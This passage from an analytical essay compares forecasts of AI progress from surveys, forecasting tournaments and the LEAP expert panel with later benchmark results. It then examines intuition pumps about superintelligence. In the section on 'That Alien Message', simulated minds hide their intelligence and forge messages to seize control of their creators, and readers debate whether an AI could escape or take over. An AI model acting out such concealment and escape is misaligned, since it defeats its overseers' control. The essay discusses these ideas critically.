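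People expected far less change in their own work. Only 5 per cent of American workers thought that AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current job by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Both groups could be right, because most Americans don't write software for a living. Anthropic's staff also reported larger time savings from AI. Of the American adults who used it at work, 26 per cent said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed, so the gap in reported savings may partly reflect how enthusiastic people are about the tools.

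Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what would happen if it could.

The claim that lay people expect too little has more support on specific questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public's median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2037, while the experts' was 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also places the public among those who most underestimated recent progress. The public can therefore give early dates for superintelligence and still give late ones for software tasks.

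Polls about whether to slow AI down are weak evidence of how fast people expect it to advance. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Someone may want a slowdown because they expect superintelligence soon, or because they dislike what present systems are doing to jobs.

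### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and their results depend heavily on which of them replied.

| Group | Replies | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 5% | 50% |
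| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 5% | 55% |

People from the conferences on general intelligence gave 72 of the 170 replies, which raised the overall median for thirty years to 75 per cent. Many of them were committed to building general AI, and they knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted the conferences. Readers who trust the most-cited authors more can use that group's figure of 50 per cent instead, though it comes from only 29 people.

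About 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her colleagues reported the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. In theory, if half of those who replied hold an opinion, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent. A difference that large is very unlikely, and Grace and colleagues checked for bias in who took part. But such checks can only compare people who replied with people who didn't on things known about both, such as their publications, and not on the opinions themselves.

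Payment and reminders can raise response rates only if researchers have a list of people to invite. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark published a book about advanced AI, *Life 3.0*, with an online survey that anyone could take. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked when AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks and whether people wanted superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, posted the answers of the first 14,866 people.

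The institute's participants were interested enough in superintelligence to find the survey, so its results don't measure public opinion with the precision of a random sample that size, in which chance would usually move a percentage by less than one point. The institute also displayed earlier answers on the page inviting people to take part, so later participants could see what others thought before answering. The 1,026 Swedes are a far better guide to public opinion, even though three-quarters of those invited didn't respond.

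People who came to a public event at Harvard University about the risk of human extinction from AI answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among 1,321 researchers in the earlier survey. Changes to the question and AI's progress in the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but people who aren't worried about extinction are also less likely to attend an event about it.

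### Whether people have a view before they are asked

When asked about something they have never considered, many people form an opinion on the spot. One way to see this is in the main 2023 round of the AIMS survey, in which Anthis and colleagues asked 1,169 Americans whether AI could ever be sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as happiness and suffering. About 24 per cent said it never could, and 38 per cent chose "not sure".

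The same survey asked how many years it would take for AI to become sentient. Participants could enter a number, say it had already happened or say it never would, but they couldn't say they weren't sure. This time only 10 per cent said never. If everyone answered both questions, more than half of the people who said AI could never be sentient also gave a number of years or said it already was.

The median answer to the second question was five years, the same as for superintelligence. AIMS didn't ask whether superintelligence was possible, so the same comparison can't be made for it. But its questions about superintelligence had the same format, and some of the answers were probably guesses by people who would have preferred to say they didn't know.

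AI researchers may not have a settled view either. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that most AI researchers don't think about automated AI research. Müller and Bostrom assumed that their participants needed some preparation, so before asking when human-level machines would arrive, they asked which research methods would contribute most to them. This may have produced more careful answers, but it also means the results describe what participants thought after a prompt, not before it.

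A researcher with a settled view would not predict a later date for automating every occupation than for automating every task. AI Impacts asked each participant only one of the two questions, so its results can't show how many would have noticed the conflict and changed an answer if asked both.

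## How have forecasts of AI progress compared with events?

Nobody can yet check AI researchers' predictions about superintelligence, but the dates they predicted for many smaller advances have passed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023 and found that six were too early and six too late. The researchers correctly expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, but they also expected it to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, which it still hadn't done by 2023.

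Levermore (2023) graded the same survey and also found no overall bias toward dates that were too early or too late. By his reading, the researchers had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made the forecasts less accurate. He warned that some of his verdicts were subjective, and that accuracy over a few years may be weak evidence of accuracy over decades.

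The researchers' errors balanced out overall because they ran in opposite directions. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, progress in language and programming was faster than the researchers expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower. If Grace had asked about more robotics tasks and fewer writing tasks, the same researchers would have looked too optimistic.

She repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came sooner than the median forecast date and none came later. In eight of the nine cases, the researchers had given the milestone less than a 10 per cent chance of coming so soon. Some of these milestones had been reached before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected AI to play that well in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months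 after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that people without a worked-out view choose a delay that sounds reasonable. If they always think a task is about six years away, they will predict 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six years that a fixed delay would produce. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a similar pattern. Of 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers have since given earlier dates for three and later dates for 15. The 2016 group may therefore have been partly lucky that their habitual delays fit the next few years.

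### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting contests, underestimated AI progress on two benchmarks. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked a group of them to forecast the best scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, they expected the best model to get 13 per cent, and it got 50. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57 per cent, and the result was 68. Steinhardt's own guess for MATH had been even lower than theirs, according to Planned Obsolescence. He made new forecasts a year later, and both results fell near the middle of his range.

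In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about threats to humanity. Thirty-eight of the questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened with AI:

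| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These forecasters weren't cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times the actual amount of carbon dioxide from the air.

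Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

### The LEAP panel

The institute's newer project surveys the same people repeatedly to track changes in their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

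Each month the panel gets a new survey, which took the median expert 44 minutes in the early rounds. For many of the questions, panellists give a middle guess, a low figure that they think the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. For example, the median expert thought that AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, and gave a 25 per cent chance that the share would be below 9 per cent. Panellists also write down their reasons.

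In the first three surveys, experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists hardly differed as groups, but individual experts disagreed. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from this disagreement, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. Most of the experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

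The panel has since raised its expectations slightly. In its first survey and its eighth, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Level 10 is a change as large as the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

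### A forecast about colleagues

One of LEAP's first results was reported in a way that the answers didn't support. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent would choose rapid progress. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23 per cent chance of a future in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer by itself. A reader replied that the institute had probably misreported the result.

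The share of people who will call progress rapid is different from the chance that it will be rapid, and a forecast of the first doesn't reveal the forecaster's view of the second. A panellist might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23 per cent of her colleagues will still call it rapid. She would answer 23 per cent, even though she gives rapid progress no chance. Another panellist might see a 23 per cent chance of changes so dramatic that everyone would call them rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to. He would also answer 23 per cent if he averaged over the two cases.

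One of the report's authors defended the method, arguing that when a question has no objective answer, researchers can reward people for predicting what a group will say and score them against the group's later verdict. This is a reasonable way to score such questions, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. In December 2025 the institute corrected the report and the announcement, which now describe the figure as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose rapid progress.

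The same reader had complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, by 2030 AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. The author answered that panellists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could still choose "slow". That is fair, but when even the slowest option is ambitious, rapid progress may seem a less extreme choice than it is.

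LEAP's best-known date, 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), also depends on the panel's future opinion. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. This is a higher standard than human-level AI as defined at the start. The panel gave the probability that more than half of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this, if it happened. The median expert answered 80 per cent and 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters answered 80 per cent and 2047.

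This time the answer is a probability, but it is the probability that a panel will agree AGI has arrived. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2050. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of agreement by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, but these figures assume that the panel agrees this century, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't. An even chance overall therefore requires a conditional chance of 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which the median expert's forecast reaches in the late 2050s.

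### Mathematics, code and longer tasks

AI has already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts that have a clear answer.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | experts: 14% in 2026 | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success | experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
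| Yearly rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Only 23 per cent of the experts expected AI to score 90 per cent or more by 2030, but it did so in 2026. The median member of the public had expected a score of 50 per cent by 2030.

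The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53 per cent for the end of that year. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so the scores correspond to five and eight problems solved. Both figures could be right if another system, or another attempt, solved three more. The institute had described its 33 per cent as a minimum.

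The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, since 14 per cent is about two problems. But a benchmark this small can't measure ability precisely. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each problem, luck alone will typically move its score by about two problems in either direction. The same reader noted that earlier models had together solved three different problems, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that any AI had solved.

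When the April 2026 survey opened, the longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability, which METR calls its time horizon, took a person 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

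The experts' low forecast, a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, implies doubling about every seven months. That was the long-run trend, so exponential growth bias doesn't explain the low number. The experts used a sensible rate that turned out to be out of date. Their forecast of 2030 for eight-hour tasks is harder to reconcile with any trend, because doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters predicted 2028.

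### Todd's scores for himself and others

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel the year before, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI researchers had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. When company leaders said something was six months away, six to 18 months would have been a better estimate.

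This ranking doesn't hold for every question. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for eight-hour tasks. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, their median date for AI to beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark was also earlier, at 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on that benchmark. Although that falls short of beating superforecasters, even the 2028 date looks late.

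Todd had expected faster progress than most panellists. Three of his five formal forecasts were within the ranges he had given, and the other two underestimated the speed of progress. His FrontierMath forecast was far too low: he predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and AI had passed that score by the end of 2025. He predicted 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro. His forecasts of six hours for METR's 80 per cent time horizon and of the share of work done with AI still looked about right in October.

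He gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also misread rises in low scores, treating a move from 2 to 4 per cent as a gain of two points that would be followed by another two. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which such a rise is closer to a doubling.

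The curve is based on the odds of a right answer. If each step in ability doubles the odds, a score that starts at 2 per cent rises to 4, 8, 14, 25, 40 and then 57. Someone who adds two points each time expects only 14 per cent after six steps. The score itself can't keep doubling, because 57 per cent cannot become 114, and three more steps raise it only to 91. A forecaster who learns to double low scores therefore also has to learn when to stop doubling. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

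### A famous open problem

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away. He adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem less than two years after the survey, in September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

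The wording of the question may account for part of the gap. AI Impacts gives half of its participants years and asks for probabilities, and gives the other half probabilities and asks for years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the first group gave an even chance of machines doing every task better than people within 34 years, while the second group gave an even chance within 17 years. The combined answer was 24 years. If answers about mathematics varied in the same proportion, asking only for years would have moved the mathematics forecast from 2054 to about 2046, which is still 20 years late.

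The researchers' predicted date had not been getting closer either. The 2023 survey put the same milestone 27 years away, in 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A survey a year later gave a date a few years after that, though the two surveys may have summarised their answers differently. This resembles Alexander's fixed delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. If these did, AI researchers as a whole would have given even later dates.

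LEAP asked an easier version of the question, which also counts AI that substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040. A quarter of experts gave it more than 81 per cent, and another quarter gave it less than 30 per cent. The panel was therefore much less surprised than the researchers in the survey, although few of its members can have expected the result in 2026.

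Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had assumed that a model which could solve hard problems with known answers would still be some way from producing a new insight. Many mathematicians would have assumed the same about a student. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. It includes many numerical predictions that can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, calculated that the real figures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75 per cent after a preliminary look at newer data. At 65 per cent,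 a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality, and at 75 per cent it takes 16 months.

The clearest overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation also rose more slowly than predicted, while its revenue grew slightly faster.

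The overall percentage depends on the grading method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the pace rose to 75 per cent even on the early data. For METR's time horizons, they found progress at 104 per cent of the pace in one version of their forecast and 66 per cent in another, because the graph they originally published contained an error. *AI 2027* also describes the path they thought most likely, but they thought a later date more probable than an earlier one, so they expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario.

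A larger group of forecasters also overestimated how well AI would score on SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through social media or an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
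|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24 per cent. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already above earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025. About two-thirds of the participants answered after the announcement, so they could base their forecasts on a score of 24 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

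Still, a group that expected very fast progress forecast one year of it roughly correctly, while more cautious groups' forecasts were too low. This doesn't prove that the group's long-range views are right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. A person can predict next year's benchmark scores and still think benchmarks have little to do with replacing human workers.

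Famous people have made bolder predictions, with worse results. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme, so its success rate of one in five doesn't describe company leaders in general. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss. Another of the four was a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, a mark Anthropic passed for its own code in 2026.

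### Ability, revenue and jobs

Forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. The 421 forecasters were close on most benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that forecasters who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only about $19 billion even with the correct one. *AI 2027* was too low as well. It projected annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

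Forecasters also underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. According to Todd, most expected it to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7 per cent.

Forecasters did better on output and employment. Todd and most others expected no large effect on either by now, and he sees none so far. This is consistent with the fast growth in revenue, because $100 billion is only about a third of one per cent of an economy the size of America's. But "no large effect" is an easy prediction to get right while a change is still small. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that predicted no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Forecasters' success on employment so far is therefore little evidence of how well they would foresee sudden job losses.

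Forecasters overestimated the public reaction to AI. The median participant in Epoch AI's survey thought that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

### How many separate mistakes there were

A single mistake can make several forecasts too low, so a run of low forecasts may be weaker evidence of a general bias than it looks. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

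But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If one surprise about language models was enough to produce all four results, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest of their individual probabilities. That is 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters, or one in 43, and 8.6 per cent for the experts, or one in 12. One in 43 still counts against the superforecasters, but good forecasters are occasionally surprised by a one-in-12 event.

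The misses of 2025 and 2026 overlap in the same way. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizons mostly measure mathematics and programming that a computer can check, and the same few models raised all three. Todd attributes his misses to not knowing whether the faster trend would last. This single judgement made several of his forecasts too low. If the trend had reverted, most of them would have been too high.

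Misses from separate years are better evidence of bias than misses from a single year, and forecasts were too low in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026. These misses support the claim that experts and superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated language models on tests with clear answers. They don't establish a general bias, since forecasters have also overestimated progress on robots, games and SWE-bench. A broader test would need questions whose answers don't all depend on the same models, such as when household robots will work without help or when AI will discover a successful drug.

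A good record on forecasting questions might not identify the people to trust about superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

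## Can analogies, videos and simulation games improve people's judgement?

If forecasters with good records underestimate AI, people who have never thought about it may need help to judge it at all. Writers on superintelligence often offer intuition pumps, which are thought experiments, images or analogies meant to make a conclusion feel natural. Others run games that simulate several years of AI progress in an afternoon.

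These methods can change people's minds without making their judgements more accurate. Suppose a talk raises a listener's guess about a machine's speed from twice a person's to a million times, and the right answer is ten times. Her guess was out by a factor of five before the talk and is out by a factor of 100,000 after it. Researchers can tell whether her judgement improved only by comparing her guesses with a known answer. Schonger and Sele could do this when they taught people about doubling times, because they could calculate the size of their imaginary epidemic.

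### People as still as plants

After about 12 years of explaining the dangers of AI, Andrew Critch said that people often asked him for a story of how AI could go wrong, thought of a way to prevent that particular disaster, and stopped worrying. So he began talking about speed first. He shows people a film of a train pulling into a station, slowed so much that the people waiting hardly move. Then he asks them to imagine humans standing around like plants while AI systems all over the world make decisions ten million times faster than we do.

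The comparison shows that a fast machine could take many steps between one human decision and the next. This corrects the natural mistake of picturing a conflict with an AI as a conversation in which both sides take turns. A defender of the video pointed out that a speed ratio of 100 would be enough, because the slower side in a war or a contest between two companies would in effect get only about four days a year.

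Other parts of the comparison need separate arguments. Plants can't switch us off or cut off our electricity, so accepting the comparison means already accepting that people would be helpless. Critch also says that the machines could take people apart for fuel or carbon, much as we do with plants. That assumes they would want to, which doesn't follow from their speed.

The film is a poor guide to the speed ratio, too. One reader questioned whether it was really slowed a hundredfold, and calculated from the frame rates (1,300 a second in the camera, 50 on the screen) that the true figure was 26. At that ratio, the two minutes of film show a train taking 4.6 seconds to stop. At ten million to one, the same scene would last about a year and a half. By coincidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's standard service writes about 20 times as fast as a very fast typist, so the film shows roughly the advantage in writing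 speed that current machines have. Nothing like present hardware could reach the ratio of ten million to one that viewers hear.

Critch tried his argument on about 30 people and showed the video to about half of them. He reported that everyone seemed more thoughtful after the comparison with plants, and that those who saw the video seemed to spend much longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong.

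This is weak evidence even that the video persuades people. Critch didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so he may have shown the video to those who already seemed interested. He also did the persuading and judged whether it worked. The video paused the conversation for about 30 seconds, and a silence of that length might have produced more ideas on its own. Nobody checked whether the ideas were good, and a person who thinks of ten impossible disasters doesn't understand AI better than someone who thinks of one likely disaster.

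Several readers objected that the film encourages people to forget that faster thinking can't speed up some things, such as machinery and human replies. Others answered that an AI could talk to thousands of people at once, hang up on anyone who refused to help, and hire people for physical work. Companies that let AI act without waiting for human approval would also have an advantage over those that didn't, so the delays might shrink. The main critic accepted that talking to many people at once would be an advantage, but thought a revolt organised by an AI still depended on too many people to be convincing.

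The same critic sensibly suggested that the video helps if it persuades people who dismissed the subject that it deserves research, but is useless or worse if it makes viewers forget that physical processes take time.

Another reader complained that the video suggests a human mind running faster, when an AI might understand the world very differently. The video's defender replied that, for someone who sees no risk at all, it is still more accurate than most short arguments, because machines would have a speed advantage in most possible futures. That is a fair defence of the premise, but viewers can still leave with a very wrong idea of how large the advantage is.

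### What slow motion does to viewers

Psychologists have tested how slow motion affects judgement, though with crimes and sport instead of AI. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, ran four experiments with 1,610 people. Some watched security footage of a real murder, and others watched an illegal tackle in American football. People who saw the footage in slow motion were more likely to think the act was intentional.

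According to Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, nearly four times as many juries would have voted unanimously for first-degree murder if their members had seen the video in slow motion. A small effect on each juror would be enough to produce that increase. If 12 jurors decide independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of voting for the verdict, 7 per cent of juries will be unanimous. If each juror's chance rises to just under 90 per cent, about 26 per cent of juries will be.

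Scientific American's *Slo-mo Made Him Do It* reports that the effect remained when the researchers put a timer on the screen. It shrank but didn't disappear when people saw the footage at both speeds. Converse suggests that viewers have more time to think during a slow film and assume that the people in it did too.

If he is right, Critch's film could partly defeat its purpose, which is to make viewers realise how little the people on the platform could do in the time available. Slow motion may make those people seem to have plenty of time. Telling viewers the true speed might not correct the impression, since a timer didn't. The original length of a scene is the length of the clip multiplied by its playback speed, but *Time and video speed perception* points out that it is unclear whether people do anything like this calculation in their heads.

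The evidence is less consistent for expert viewers. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, showed 80 elite English football officials 60 incidents at either normal or quarter speed. The officials judged 53.8 per cent of contacts deliberate in slow motion and 56.3 per cent at normal speed, but chance could easily explain the difference. Slow motion made them judge the worst fouls more severely and the moderately bad ones less severely. The earlier sports experiment had used a single tackle and non-expert online participants, so either the officials' training or the wider choice of incidents could explain the different result.

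*The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees tended to choose harsher penalties after slow-motion clips. Mather and Breivik add that the referees' decisions in that study were no more accurate in slow motion than at normal speed. Researchers can compare football referees' decisions with a standard, which they can't do for judgements about superintelligence. Without that standard, the harsher penalties might have been mistaken for better judgement.

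### Aliens, apes and a country of geniuses

Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" puts the reader in the position of the faster minds. In *That Alien Message the Animation*, an adaptation by Arthur Frost that Yudkowsky reviewed, the people of an imaginary Earth are much cleverer than we are, and one in a thousand is as clever as Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every 1.005 seconds. After a month and a half, the flickers have supplied about four million bits, which form a picture. Another picture comes ten years later. From the first four pictures, people work out most of the physics of another universe.

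In the story, slow-witted, five-dimensional aliens are simulating this Earth and trying to teach its people the word "rock". The people hide their intelligence, get onto the aliens' internet, and send forged emails that lead the aliens to make proteins. These assemble into tiny machines that the people control. By the time the people are ready to act, they have worked for a million years, while less than three hours have passed for the aliens.

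The story corrects the assumption that a machine can learn only what we mean to tell it. A more capable mind with more time could draw conclusions the sender never thought of. But the story's speed ratio is extreme. A million years in 167 minutes is a ratio of about three billion, 300 times even the usual ten million.

A reader of the adaptation criticised other parts of the analogy. The people in the story have a whole universe to compute and run experiments in, whereas an AI has only the computers we give it. Nobody could work out how an alien reproduces from a film of it touching a rock, because too many explanations would fit. The aliens also have no experience of simulated minds, but we will have dealt with many weaker AI systems, and perhaps some alarming failures, before anyone builds a superintelligence. The story also gives its people years to think between pictures. An ordinary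 chatbot does no thinking between messages, although an AI agent on a long task is closer to the story.

One defender replied that no analogy is strong enough to reason from directly, and that people should instead use stories to better understand how something works, then make predictions from that understanding. This is good advice, but it removes most of an intuition pump's appeal, which is that the listener can skip that work.

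The comparison with apes is about ability rather than speed. In one version, apes debate whether to create humans. Some expect humans to share ape values because they will be descended from apes. Others worry that humans will reach the highest bananas or lure leopards to the colony, but none imagines a zoo. The comparison shows that people can't list all the ways a more capable mind might defeat them, so failing to think of one isn't very reassuring.

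The comparison with humans and apes also brings in assumptions about what an AI would be like. Humans evolved to survive and compete for land and food, but an AI gets its goals from training, which may or may not produce similar drives. Apes never designed or tested us, as we do with AI. A single human raised alone in a forest would be no great threat to apes, because our power comes largely from knowledge built up over many generations. Most importantly, the comparison assumes that AI will be as far above us as we are above apes, so it gives people who doubt this no reason to change their minds.

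Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a more hopeful picture in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The analogy is useful for anyone who thinks of AI as one assistant in one chat window, because companies can run many copies at once.

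But copies of a single model share its blind spots, so they are less able to catch one another's mistakes than a real country's experts, who have different training. GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always failed the same few questions in Kelly and colleagues' tests, so a million copies would mostly agree on a wrong answer to those questions. Even the best models also fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test, although the word "geniuses" suggests people who can manage ordinary office work. Amodei discussed how slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would limit the geniuses, but people who repeat the phrase usually leave that out.

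### Arguments on paper and on stage

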